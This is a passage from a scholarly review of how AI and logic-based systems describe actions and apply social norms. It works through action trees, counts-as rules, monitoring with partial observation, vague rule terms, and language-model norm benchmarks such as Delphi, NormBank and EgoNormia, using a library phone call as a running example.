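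The result is an action tree, a diagram that Mikhail adapts from Goldman. The trunk runs from the agent's bodily movement through the means to the goal, and side effects branch off it. In the trolley dilemma, the trunk is "throws the switch, turns the train, saves the five", and "causes the train to hit one man" is on a branch. In another version, a bystander pushes a man off a footbridge so that the man's body will stop the train. The trunk is then "pushes the man, stops the train, saves the five", so pushing the man, which is a battery, is a means to the goal.

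Mikhail combines the tree with the principle of double effect. Under this principle, a harm that would be forbidden as a goal or a means can be permissible as a side effect if the good outweighs it and the agent has no better alternative. That would explain why people often accept throwing the switch but reject pushing the man, although the same number of people die. It also partly explains what makes a description relevant, since a forbidden description counts differently on the trunk, which contains the goal and means, than on a branch, which contains side effects.

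In the library, the trunk would be "whispers, asks the caller to wait, takes the call outside", with "disturbs a neighbour" on a branch. This fits the intuition that a small disturbance is acceptable as a side effect, but whispering to annoy the neighbour is not. But the tree does not settle whether the whisper is phone talk. "Phone talk" is a broader classification of the same two words, not a cause, means or side effect of the whisper, and the ban has no exception for phone talk that wasn't the speaker's aim.

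### Testing how people represent actions

Working out the agent's intentions is the hardest of Mikhail's steps, since the same movement fits very different plans. Somebody who throws the switch might want to save the five or might have a grudge against the man on the other track. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) studied how adults and preschool children identify the goal of an action that has more than one salient effect. They propose that people have a "good intention prior" and assume the agent wanted the good effect and not the bad one unless there is evidence otherwise. Their experiments supported this proposal in both age groups.

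In other 2018 work, the same three researchers tested the trees themselves. They showed participants moral dilemmas and asked about sentences that join two descriptions with "by" or "in order to". If people represent the switch case as Mikhail claims, they should accept that the bystander killed the man by throwing the switch, but deny that the bystander threw the switch in order to kill him. For two classic dilemmas, the answers mostly fitted the predicted trees, although some were unexpected and led to follow-up studies.

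The results support the idea that people separate means from side effects. They are weaker evidence that the tree produces the verdict. In at least one experiment that used both kinds of sentence, people's answers did not relate to their moral judgments in the way the theory predicts.

Moral judgments may in turn affect how people describe an act. In *Action trees and moral judgment*, Joshua Knobe reports experiments in which people's moral judgments appeared to change the action tree. In *Kill or die*, De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues found that participants chose different verbs for different versions of the trolley problem, and that these choices mirrored their judgments of wrongness. In *Acting Intentionally and the Side-Effect Effect*, Leslie, Knobe and Cohen found that even preschoolers say an agent brought about a foreseen side effect "on purpose" if it was morally bad, but not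 if it was good, although the agent disavowed it in both cases.

This seems to contradict a good intention prior, but the two findings may be compatible. The prior is only a starting assumption, and an observer has reason to drop it when an agent knows an action will cause harm and does it anyway. Another explanation is that people say "on purpose" to express disapproval. Researchers still dispute the experiments that try to separate this from a real difference in how people understand the action.

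The main problem for a computational model is the order of description and judgment. A program that takes a written account as input is designed as if the description comes before the verdict. If the witness wrote "killed" instead of "let die" because they already disapproved, the program will match the act to a norm against killing and present the witness's opinion as a result of the analysis. A model that starts from video would not depend on the witness's choice of verb, but it would still need a way to select one.

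### Descriptions that depend on intention

Some descriptions are true only if the agent has a certain intention or belief. Suppose the owner whispers "hold on" but plans to switch the phone off as soon as they are outside. The movement and the sound are the same as before, but the owner is now deceiving the caller. A reader who walks out with someone else's umbrella steals it if she knows it isn't hers, but makes a mistake if she thinks it is.

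Davidson describes how a reason can place an action in a setting of rules and conventions. By learning why someone acted, an observer may discover that the agent conceived the action as a lie, an insult, the repayment of a debt or a knight's gambit in chess. A system whose norms use such terms must also work out how the agent conceived the action. This qualifies Malle's claim that norm judgments need little information beyond the action, because some actions are defined partly by the agent's state of mind.

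*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on moral judgment, describes how observers identify an action and then consider the agent's intention when they judge wrongness or blame. With lying, observers need the intention earlier, to identify the action, because without it there is no lie to judge.

Other norms don't require a particular mental state. A book is overdue whether its borrower forgot it or kept it out of spite, and someone who answers a call absent-mindedly is still talking on the phone. Kupfer and colleagues note the same variation in legal systems, where some offences require a guilty mind and others involve strict liability. A program therefore needs a definition of each action word in its norms that specifies whether a mental state is required.

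Someone who asks before acting, "May I take this umbrella, which isn't mine?", has stated the necessary belief, that the umbrella isn't theirs. An observer has to infer that belief, and people make such inferences inconsistently. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment by Mark Alicke in which a driver caused an accident while speeding home. Participants attributed worse mental states to him, such as recklessness or selfishness, if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary gift. In another study they cite, participants attributed more intention to wrongdoers from a political or racial outgroup than to wrongdoers from their own group, although the information was identical.

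Two people who agree that stealing is forbidden could therefore watch someone leave with an umbrella and disagree about whether it was theft. A program that learned the word "steal" from people's labels could pick up the same bias, and inspecting the program's norms would not reveal it.

### Descriptions that already contain the verdict

"Murder is forbidden" looks like a norm that a program could apply, but if "murder" means wrongful killing, the program runs in a circle:

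1. To apply the norm, it has to establish whether a killing was murder.
2. To establish that, it has to know whether the killing was wrongful.
3. To know that, it needs a norm about which killings are wrongful, and "murder is forbidden" does not say.

Mikhail avoids the circularity by treating murder as intentional homicide, which a judge can establish from what the agent did and intended, without using the word "wrongful". Because this definition also covers some killings in self-defence, he speaks only of a prima facie case, one that holds unless the agent has a justification. The exceptions must then specify which killings are justified, and a program can at least represent that as a separate rule.

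Many everyday words combine a verdict with factual content. Somebody who says "massacre" disapproves of what happened, but also reports that many people died. A program can keep the report and ignore the disapproval. "Stealing" is harder because part of its meaning, that the taker had no right to the object, isn't visible in the movement. The program can look that up in the rules about who owns what. Counts-as rules link rules like these to observable facts.

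Some words in a rule leave room for disagreement even when all the facts are known. If the library changed its sign to "No inappropriate use of phones", everyone could agree with it, including a reader who had been on the phone for half an hour, because that reader could consider the call appropriate.

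## How a system matches conduct to the words of a norm

A sign that reads "No talking on the phone" is clearer than one against "inappropriate use", but a microphone records only sound, which a system must still match to the words "talking on the phone". Researchers have proposed several ways to match such recordings to the words of a norm, but all of them start from conduct that somebody has already partly described.

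| Method | What it needs | What it returns | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts-as rules | Facts, in the vocabulary of the rules | A description in the norm's vocabulary | Nobody wrote a rule for the fact |
| Action hierarchy | A named action, and a record of which actions are kinds of which | The verdicts that the action inherits | A link is wrong or missing |
| Partial monitoring | Recognised actions, with gaps | "Violated", "obeyed" or "unknown" | It misses violations or raises false alarms |
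| Purpose | The effects of the conduct and the norm's purpose | Whether the norm should cover the conduct | People disagree about the purpose |
| Precedents | The features of the case, and earlier decisions | Whether the word applies, or no answer | The list of features omits something important |

### Counts-as rules

The philosopher John Searle gave constitutive rules their usual form, "X counts as Y in context C". In *Speech Acts* (1969) he contrasted them with regulative rules, which govern conduct that exists anyway. A library's rule about whispering is regulative, since people can whisper without it. Constitutive rules make a new kind of conduct possible, as the rules of football do by defining what counts as scoring a goal.

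What a term covers can change while the norms that use it keep their wording. Balke, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2013) give the example of money in *Norms in MAS*. Centuries ago, only coins of certain metals counted as money. Later, the promissory notes of certain people did too, and today most money is data in a computer. A program that stores "this counts as money" separately from "you must pay your debts" needs only one rule edited to follow such a change.

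Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned Searle's formula into logic in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). Their subject was powers such as a priest's power to marry a couple by performing a ceremony, which would have no such effect if a guest performed it. They write A ⇒ₛ B for "A counts as B in institution s", and use a second operator, Dₛ, for what holds according to that institution:

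(A ⇒ₛ B) → Dₛ(A → B)

The index s allows the same act to count differently in different institutions. A phone owner who answers a call and listens in silence may be "on a call" under the phone company's contract but not under the library's rules. The arrow is also weaker than the ordinary "if … then", because adding a condition can cancel it. If signing a form counts as joining the library, it doesn't follow that signing it at gunpoint does.

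Davide Grossi, John-Jules Meyer and Frank Dignum, in *The Many Faces of Counts-as* (2008), found that "counts as" has more than one meaning. It can **classify**, which means that in every situation the context allows, whatever is A is also B. Or it can **constitute**, which means that "A is B" is itself one of the rules that define the context. One of their examples concerns vehicles:

1. The regulations contain a rule that conveyances for people or goods count as vehicles. This constitutes.
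2. Bicycles are conveyances for people or goods. This is true everywhere, whatever the regulations contain.
3. Under these regulations, therefore, bicycles count as vehicles. This classifies.

Nobody wrote line 3, and the people who wrote line 1 may not have thought of bicycles. When a program reaches an absurd verdict, the distinction shows what the institution can change. A park authority can rewrite line 1, but it can't change the fact that bicycles carry people.

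In the library, the chain from sensor to norm might have four links. X is the owner of the phone.

| From | To | What the program has to know | When the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound comes from X's mouth while X holds a phone | X is speaking | What speech sounds like | X is coughing or humming |
| X is speaking | X is speaking to a caller | Whether a call is open, and whom X is addressing | X is apologising to a neighbour |
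| X is speaking to a caller | X is talking on the phone | How the library uses "talking on the phone" | No rule mentions two whispered words |
| X is talking on the phone | X is talking on the phone in a library | Where X is, and which rooms count as the library | X is in the library's café |

The first two links are factual inferences, and better sensors would improve them. The third depends on what the library has decided, which even a perfect recording of the whisper would not show. The fourth requires both kinds of information, because a sensor can locate X but only the library can decide whether the rule covers its café. If the library has no rule for whispers, the program can't complete the chain, so it either reports that no norm applies, which makes the whisper permissible under permissive closure, or asks someone.

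Counts-as rules usually start from facts such as "X is speaking to a caller", which another program must first produce. *Monitoring norms*, a survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, describes how this works in video surveillance. Software detects short-term activities in individual frames, such as walking, running or being inactive, and then combines them into long-term ones, such as two people meeting, a fight, or someone leaving an object unattended. Norms mostly mention the long-term activities. The survey also reports that most work on software agents monitors states instead of actions, possibly because actions are harder to recognise. For example, it is easier to establish from a camera image that a phone is on the desk than that its owner is answering a call.

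### Norms on general actions and their kinds

A program's name for an action may not appear in any norm. For example, a library's rules may mention talking on the phone, while the program has recorded "whispering to a caller". An action hierarchy lets the program match the two by recording that whispering to a caller is a kind of talking on the phone, which is a kind of talking.

Olson uses such a hierarchy in the defeasible deontic inheritance calculus, a set of rules for working out what a person considers obligatory, optional or impermissible from their statements over time. An earlier version appeared in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024), and the dissertation corrects its rules.

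A prohibition passes down the hierarchy to more specific kinds of the forbidden action, and an obligation passes up to more general actions. Both follow from the principle of inheritance in standard deontic logic. For example, not talking on the phone entails not whispering to a caller, so if not talking is obligatory, not whispering is too.

A duty to do something does not extend to each specific way of doing it, since one way is enough. Someone who must leave the room must move, but does not have to use the side door.

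| Statement | More general action | Kind of the action |
|---|---|---|
| "You must leave the room" | Moving is obligatory | Leaving by the side door is not thereby obligatory |
| "Do not talk on the phone" | Talking is not thereby forbidden | Talking on the phone about work is forbidden |
| "Whispering is optional" | Talking is not forbidden as such | Whispering a joke is not obligatory, but may be forbidden |

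The last row means that permission for an action does not automatically extend to every kind of that action. This seems right, since permission to whisper does not allow a reader to whisper threats.

People also contradict what they said earlier, and the calculus treats this as a change of mind or as a sign that the hearer inferred too much. A later statement therefore defeats inferences from an earlier one, and how much it defeats depends on the hierarchy. Suppose a cook says "Do not cook vegetables" and later "You must help me cook vegetables". The later statement only adds an exception, so the program concludes that the hearer must help with the vegetables, but that cooking peppers without helping is still forbidden. If the statements come in the reverse order, the ban completely defeats the duty to help because it covers the more general action.

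Designers of multi-agent systems often settle conflicts between norms by preferring the most specific norm, the most recent one, or the one from the highest authority. Olson argues that, for a single speaker, only recency resolves real conflicts. On this view, when the more specific norm seems to take precedence regardless of order, the two norms never conflicted. For example, "You must cook on Monday" and "helping to cook in the morning is optional" are compatible because the hearer can cook on Monday without helping anyone.

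Letting later statements override earlier ones is a sensible way to track what a person thinks now, but it works poorly for a library's regulations. If the librarian first says "No talking on the phone" and then "You may whisper briefly to a caller", the calculus treats whispering as an exception. If she says these in the opposite order, the ban cancels the permission to whisper. People state exceptions in either order, often within one sentence, and a visitor would understand the same rule both times. The defeasible logic described earlier handles this better because it ranks the specific rule above the general one.

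The wording of the permission matters even more. Sarathy and colleagues' norm permits whispering briefly in a library, without mentioning phones. Whispering and talking on the phone overlap, but neither is a kind of the other. Olson proves that when a prohibition and an "optional" norm overlap in this way, the shared part is forbidden, whichever norm came first. A program that classifies the whispered "hold on" as both whispering and talking on the phone therefore has to forbid it. To get it permitted, as most readers would judge it, someone has to either word the permission to cover phone talk specifically or stop the program from classifying the whisper as "talking on the phone".

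The calculus assumes that another program has already translated the speaker's sentences into logic, and that the hearer knows the hierarchy. Olson acknowledges that no agent will ever have complete knowledge of this kind. Without a link from "whispering to a caller" to "talking on the phone", the program would not infer that the ban applies.

### When a monitor sees only part of the conduct

So far the program had a full record of what the owner did. A real monitor misses some actions, and *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) explains that these gaps affect bans and duties differently. If phone use is banned, a camera that records someone on the phone has detected a violation, but footage of nobody on the phone doesn't prove that everyone complied. For a duty, seeing the required action proves that the agent fulfilled it, while not seeing the action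 proves a violation only if the monitor saw everything the agent did.

A monitor can sometimes infer actions it did not observe. Criado and Such describe three robots that move between offices and may not enter an office that another robot occupies. Robot 1 starts in office A, robot 2 in D and robot 3 in E. All three move at every step, but cameras cover only some corridors.

1. In the first step, the cameras see only robot 1, which goes from A to B.
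2. In the second step, they see robot 3 leaving A. It must therefore have entered A in the first step, when robot 1 occupied it. The monitor has identified a violation.
3. From D, robot 2 could only have gone to A or E in the first step. Robots occupied both, so it broke the norm too, although the monitor can't tell which office it entered.

In simulations with up to 250 robots and cameras in 40% of the corridors, a monitor that relied only on direct observation found 31% of the violations. With a fast version of this reasoning, it found 52%. It identified the forbidden action for 40% of all violations, and for the other 12% it established only that the robot had broken the norm. The method raises no false alarms if the list of possible actions is complete. For example, if robot 2 could also have stood still, step 3 would not follow. People in a library have far more options than these robots.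 A phone record might show that a call stayed open for ten minutes while the owner sat at the desk, but the owner may only have listened.

Other gaps result from sensors that can't distinguish two actions. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) defines a monitor that checks every course of events consistent with its observations. It returns "true" if all of them violate the norm, "false" if none does, and "undefined" otherwise. In the paper's example, the speed limit is 60 mph, cars drive at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. The monitor returns "true" for a car at 80 and "undefined" for the others, because the camera can't distinguish 60, which is legal, from 70, which is not.

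Their solution is to enforce a weaker norm that the monitor can check perfectly:

| Actual speed | Real limit | Enforced: nothing over 70 | Enforced: nothing over 60, with every doubtful car fined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | Obeyed | No fine | False alarm |
| 70 mph | Violated | Missed | Fine |
| 80 mph | Violated | Fine | Fine |

Alechina and colleagues choose the middle policy, so that the system never punishes anyone unfairly. For any ban, their method narrows the condition that activates it and the conduct it forbids, and widens the condition that ends it. They prove that no other norm misses fewer violations if the monitor can check it perfectly and it raises no false alarms.

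A monitor that avoids every false alarm can miss every violation. Suppose the library has a camera that records no sound but sees phones and moving lips. Someone who holds a phone to their ear and moves their lips is probably talking to a caller, but may be answering a neighbour. If nothing the camera sees guarantees phone talk, the weakened ban forbids nothing, and the monitor never reports anyone.

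A designer who finds this too cautious has to accept false alarms, possibly many. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 visitors talk on the phone, and that the software flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It flags 9 people who talked on the phone and about 50 who didn't, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more calls. The right balance depends on what happens after an alarm. A librarian who glances over does little harm, but automatically suspending someone's borrowing rights could be a serious injustice.

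A monitor's policy is a poor guide to the norm. Driving at 70 can be forbidden on a road where nobody is fined for it, so a program that learned the limit from the fines would learn the wrong norm. When software can't recognise the conduct a norm covers, it may check a substitute. Alechina and colleagues mention a university that requires lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. A program can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text, even though a lecturer could pass that check with meaningless text.

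Few systems have faced these problems in practice. According to Dastani and colleagues' 2018 survey, most architectures for normative multi-agent systems include a monitor only as an abstract, unimplemented component.

### When the word itself is vague

Even a system that observes an action perfectly can't always tell whether a norm covers it, because the norm's words may have no definite boundary. The example of a park that bans vehicles, which Awad and colleagues used to discuss exceptions, comes from a 1958 article by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. He argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the rule's wording doesn't settle whether roller skates or a toy car count as vehicles. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this "open texture". He thought it unavoidable because the people who write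 rules can't foresee every combination of facts.

Lon Fuller replied to Hart's article in the year it appeared, 1958, arguing that even the core depends on purpose. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but if veterans want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, it is unclear whether the ban on vehicles applies. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man has nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. Another has settled down on a bench with a pillow and blanket but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Under a literal reading, only the first man breaks the rule, whereas under a reading based on its purpose, only the second does.

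"Talking on the phone" has the same problems. A reader who signs on a video call is having a phone conversation but makes no noise. A reader who listens to a caller on loudspeaker disturbs the whole room without talking.

In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida tested how ordinary people judge acts that break the wording of a rule but not its purpose, or its purpose but not its wording. Both affected whether participants thought that someone had broken the rule, and the wording mattered more overall. Purpose had more influence when the conditions encouraged spontaneous answers, and wording had more when they encouraged analysis.

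Hannikainen and colleagues extended this work to 15 countries in *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022). People mostly relied on a rule's wording, to a degree that varied between countries, and legal experts did so more than laypeople. In a further experiment, participants kept closer to the literal meaning when they were rewarded for matching another person's answer without communicating. This makes sense because people can all read a rule's wording but may disagree about its purpose.

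These results count against a program that decides by purpose alone. It would permit the video call in sign language, which may be the better policy, but it could be wrong about what the community regards as a violation. A program that uses only the text would make the opposite mistake with the loudspeaker. The experiments don't supply a formula for combining text and purpose, because the balance between them changed with the circumstances.

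Lawyers often settle the meaning of a vague word by comparing a new case with decided ones. In the 1980s, Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about trade secrets in this way. It found the precedents most similar to a new dispute, cited them for one side, and pointed out differences or counterexamples for the other. Later systems described each case by a list of factors, each of which favours one side. Under a simple rule, a precedent settles a new case if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning that it has all the factors that favoured the winner and none against the winner that the precedent lacked.

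Suppose a librarian has decided two cases about what counts as phone talk:

| Case | Factors for "phone talk" | Factors against | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader says aloud "I'll call you back" and hangs up | Audible at the next table | Brief; no further talk at the desk | Not phone talk |
| A reader whispers to a caller for ten minutes | Long; two-way conversation | Whispered | Phone talk |
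| **New:** the owner whispers "hold on" and leaves | Audible at the next table | Brief; no further talk at the desk; whispered | ? |

The new case has every factor that counted against "phone talk" in the first precedent, plus the whisper, and no new factor in favour. The whisper is therefore not phone talk, and the ban doesn't apply. If the owner instead whispers for ten minutes to a hospital, the second precedent doesn't settle it, because that case involved no emergency. The program can then report that the question is open, which is more accurate than forcing an answer.

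The method needs no definition of "phone talk", but only because somebody has already decided that two words are "brief" and that a murmur is "audible". A language model could extract such factors from a written account, but the difficult judgments would then be left to the model. The rule also assumes that a factor always favours the same side, which might not hold for whispering in a library where staff regard whispering into a phone as an attempt to avoid detection.

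Precedents help least when an action complies with a norm's wording and every earlier decision but defeats the norm's purpose. In *Understanding the Spirit of a Norm* (2023), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argue that neither logic-based nor data-driven approaches to machine ethics have captured the spirit of a norm, and that learning from rewards will not be enough for robots that interact with people. They recommend combining learning from data with common-sense inference. They support their argument with scenarios rather than tests of a working system, but the example of the library reader who plays a caller's voice over a loudspeaker shows why it is plausible. If no earlier visitor has done this, a program has no example to learn from. It would have to infer that the ban on talking protects people who are trying to read, and that a caller's voice disturbs them as much as the phone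 owner's would. That would be a good reason to extend the ban, but the librarian might still say that the sign forbids only talking.

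## Language models as judges of norms

A language model can give a verdict on the reader who takes a call on speakerphone, although it has no record of the library's norms. It is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given a description of the scene and the question of whether the reader may do this, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word, selects one, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can start from a photograph of the reading room.

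Description, norm activation and weighing all happen inside this prediction, if they happen at all. So nobody has to record that whispering to a caller is a kind of phone talk, list emergencies as an exception, or store a night train with sleeping passengers as a context. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning consists of further predictions and doesn't draw on a list of norms.

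The drawback is that a wrong verdict is hard to trace to its cause. If a program with explicit records forbids the whispered "hold on", its author can trace the error to, say, a missing exception. A language model that forbids the whisper may have misclassified it as a conversation, given the ban too much weight, or reacted to the words "phone" and "library" appearing together. Its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, don't show which. The model can produce an explanation on request, but that explanation is another prediction and may not describe how the model reached the verdict. Researchers therefore mostly look for the cause by changing the input and comparing the verdicts.

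### Delphi and the datasets around it

Early work focused on collecting human judgments for such models to learn from. *Social Chemistry 101*, a dataset published by Maxwell Forbes and colleagues in 2020, contains everyday situations and the rules of thumb that people wrote for them, such as "It is expected that you report crimes." The dataset has separate labels for whether an action is good or bad, how strong the social pressure is for or against it, and how many people would probably agree with the rule.

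*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a language model that answers with short verdicts such as "It's wrong" or "It's rude". Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combined Social Chemistry 101 with other collections. On Norm Bank examples held out of training, Delphi gave the expected judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general model without this training. Liwei Jiang and colleagues published a journal version in 2025.

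The 92.8% measures how well Delphi reproduced the judgments in one collection, not how well its judgments match any particular community's norms. In Malle's scheme, "It's rude" is an evaluation rather than a norm judgment, since rude behaviour can be permissible.

Delphi also tended to assume a typical context. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Delphi judged it inappropriate to yell, to clench one's fists while breathing heavily, or to ask about someone's sex life. But people yell on roller coasters, athletes breathe heavily on a running track, and doctors ask patients about their sex lives at check-ups.

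Ziems and colleagues built their own dataset, NormBank, by giving annotators a place and a behaviour and asking in which circumstances the behaviour would be "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". The usual procedure is to describe a situation and ask what is appropriate. NormBank contains about 155,000 norms, with separate fields for the setting, people's roles, their attributes (such as age) and other conditions (such as the country). A norm can depend on several of these fields together. For example, a waiter may drink soda, and many people may drink soda while working, but a waiter may not do so while serving customers.

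| | What it labels | Context | Roles | Degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Rules of thumb and the actions they judge | A short description of the situation | Only if the description mentions them | Levels of social pressure |
| Delphi | Whatever action the user types | Only what the user adds | Only what the user adds | Only through the choice of words |
| NormBank | A behaviour in a setting | Separate fields | Separate field | Three labels |

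NormBank's labels merge the two conditions in the definition by Malle and colleagues. "Unexpected" covers both behaviour that is forbidden and behaviour that is merely rare, so playing the trumpet in a library and using a shelf that nobody can reach would get the same label. All the annotators were in the United States. One marked honouring one's ancestors at the Cambodian New Year as normal, while another, apparently unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected. When other people checked a sample of the norms, a majority considered only about half of them fully correct.

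*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi project, objects that a model that issues moral judgments inevitably creates and reinforces norms, even if its designers call it descriptive. This objection applies less to a judgment that names the community whose norms it describes. "The readers here forbid phone calls" is a report that someone can check by asking the readers, whereas "It's wrong" doesn't specify whose norms to check. Even an accurate report could strengthen a norm, though, if enough people asked the model before they acted.

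### Norms in first-person video

Delphi and NormBank start from words, so somebody has already described the action. Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EgoNormia*, start from video instead. Their benchmark has 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a collection of everyday activities that people filmed with cameras they were wearing. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the person with the camera could step in to help or keep a safe distance. Each question has three tasks:

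1. Select the most appropriate next action from five options.
2. Select the best justification for it.
3. Select every option that would be sensible, even if it isn't the best.

The researchers made the wrong options plausible by having a model generate actions that would suit a slightly different scene. They removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the clip, and two people checked each remaining question.

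People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7% in results from June 2025, and always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the 53.7% score doesn't show what current models can do.

The third task, judging which actions are sensible, is the closest to a norm judgment, because permissible actions need not be the best ones. Its score is the number of options that both the model and the annotators selected, divided by the number that either selected. People scored 85.1 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.7. GPT-4o scored 59.6 with the video and 55.9 without any information about the scene, so its answers depended very little on the context.

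EgoNormia tests context, action description and strength together, since the model has to understand the scene and decide which norm matters most. To separate them, Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions. Fewer than a quarter of the errors came from misperceiving the scene, and more than 70% came from reasoning about norms. Errors in ranking the norms made up a larger share of all errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for GPT-4o, and the share was larger still for people. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that more capable models struggle more with ranking, but the share would also rise if a better model made just as many ranking errors and fewer errors of other kinds.

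*EgoGapBench* (2026) reports another weakness in a pilot test with 543 EgoNormia questions. Adding an option that named an action visible in the clip made models choose that action far more often. Accuracy fell from 57.5% with an added action from another clip to 42.4% with a visible one in one set of results, and from 62.6% to 32.4% in another. The models seem to have confused what someone was doing with what the person wearing the camera should do next. If one reader in a library is on the phone, a model that makes the same mistake could recommend a phone call, even though it violates the norm.

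Some of the benchmark's answers are also disputable. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to review EgoNormia's labels, and the reviewers often found that the labels neglected safety and coordination. One clip shows a person partway through mowing a strip of lawn. The obvious next action was to keep mowing, but the benchmark's preferred answer was to rake up the clippings.

The NoRA benchmark doesn't give the model a set of answers to choose from. The model has to list the visible facts, derive reasons from them, and propose actions that the reasons support. Software compares these lists with human annotations, scores the actions, the facts and the links between them, and takes the cube root of the product of the three scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their average would be 0.63, so good facts do less to make up for a bad action than they would in an average.

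Of the 12 models in the main comparison, GPT-5.2 did best with 0.385. It scored 0.423 on facts and 0.368 on actions, and most other models scored higher on facts by a wider margin. These scores are not percentages of correct answers. Three people answered 30 of the questions, choosing one action for each, and their choices scored 0.257 on average when matched against the annotations. Trained annotators also agreed less on the best action (0.61) than on the facts (0.82) or the reasons (0.91). A low score may therefore mean that a model proposed a reasonable action that the annotators had not listed.

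### Whether relational contexts are still out of reach

In 2019, Malle and colleagues claimed that recognising the relations that define a context was "currently out of reach". These results show that this is out of date, since perception did not cause most of the errors in EgoNormia, and models did better on NoRA's facts than on its actions.

Progress in recognising actions came later than progress in recognising objects. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) reports a test in which models chose between captions that differed by one word. LaViLa, an older model, chose the right noun 74.33% of the time but the right verb only 46.61%, partly because it relied on recognising objects. Training with more difficult wrong captions raised verb accuracy by 34 percentage points. This matters for norm judgments because a rule may forbid using a phone but not leaving one on a desk.

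But models that can recognise such relations don't yet do so reliably. In one of NoRA's clips, a badminton player holds out the shuttlecock to someone nearby. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, predicted a serve across the net. It recognised the game and the objects but missed what the two people were doing together.

Malle and colleagues also warned that relations can extend over very different lengths of time, and these benchmarks barely test that. NoRA gives the models images from about five seconds of video, so the input would leave out a phone that rang a minute earlier. Neither benchmark includes sound, so the owner's whispered "hold on" would look much like an ordinary conversation.

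### Obligation, permission and wording

A model that has understood the scene and found the right norm must still draw the right conclusion from it. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues tested this last step separately in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave five models from 2024 pairs of sentences such as "You are not permitted to litter" and "It is mandatory not to litter", and asked whether one followed from the other. GPT-4o answered 84.2% of the 640 problems correctly, and 97.0% after seeing a solved example of each pattern.

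Most of the models had trouble with the simple inference from "obligatory" to "permitted", although they accepted the equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". GPT-4o denied that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". Ozeki and colleagues count this as an error but note that the wording of the permission contributed to it. GPT-4o's answer seems right, because "can choose to" normally means that an action is optional, which an obligatory action is not.

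Inferences with "or" caused more serious problems. The models tended to accept that permission to do one thing implies permission to do it or something else. They also accepted that permission to do either of two things implies permission to do each of them. Together, as explained earlier, these inferences make every action permissible as soon as one is. Ozeki and colleagues tested them separately, so the results don't show that a model asked about a library would derive permission to shout from permission to whisper. But a program that applied the model's answers one after another could derive it.

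Without solved examples, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72.3% when they contradicted it, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". People show the same tendency. This is a particular problem for norm judgments, because a model may have to report a community's norms even when they seem absurd judged by its training data.

*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) tested whether rewording changes models' verdicts. It added expressions of obligation, such as "must", to sentences and asked GPT-4o and six other models whether each sentence expressed an obligation. This increased the share of "yes" answers in every case, though including examples of careful reasoning in the prompt reduced the effect. "Must" is often good evidence of a duty, but "You must see the reading room" in a guidebook is only a recommendation.

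This tests how models interpret the vocabulary of norm strength. It does not vary the description of the action, although rewording that description would disrupt the verdict more in the library example. A useful test would describe the whisper to a model once as "answering a call" and once as "talking on the phone", keep all other facts identical, and count how often the verdict changed.

### Whose norms the model applies

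Text from the internet represents some communities far better than others, so a model trained on it may judge everyone by the norms that appear in it most often. The NormAd-ETI benchmark tests whether models adapt their judgments of etiquette to different countries. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), an audit of this benchmark, includes 22 stories in which someone in Latin America breaks a local custom about gifts. Given the country but not the custom, GPT-5.6 accepted the behaviour in 19 of the stories and Gemini-3.8 in only 1.

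GPT-5.6 may have lacked information about the customs, or it may have had the information and failed to apply it. Either way, its answers resemble permissive closure, which treats an action as permissible unless the program finds a norm against it. The comparison between the models isn't entirely fair, because the researchers had switched off GPT-5.6's hidden reasoning, whereas Gemini-3.8 always reasons before it answers. The test also used only 22 stories about one kind of custom in one region, so it provides little evidence of how either model handles cultural differences in general.

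*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn a community's norms on the spot, using invented norms that the models couldn't have met in training. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or cinema where six to ten agents follow a hidden norm, such as leaving only by a certain door or queuing in a zigzag. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see. The newcomer watches and acts for 200 steps, keeping a written hypothesis about the norm, and then has to complete new tasks without breaking it, even though the shortest route always does.

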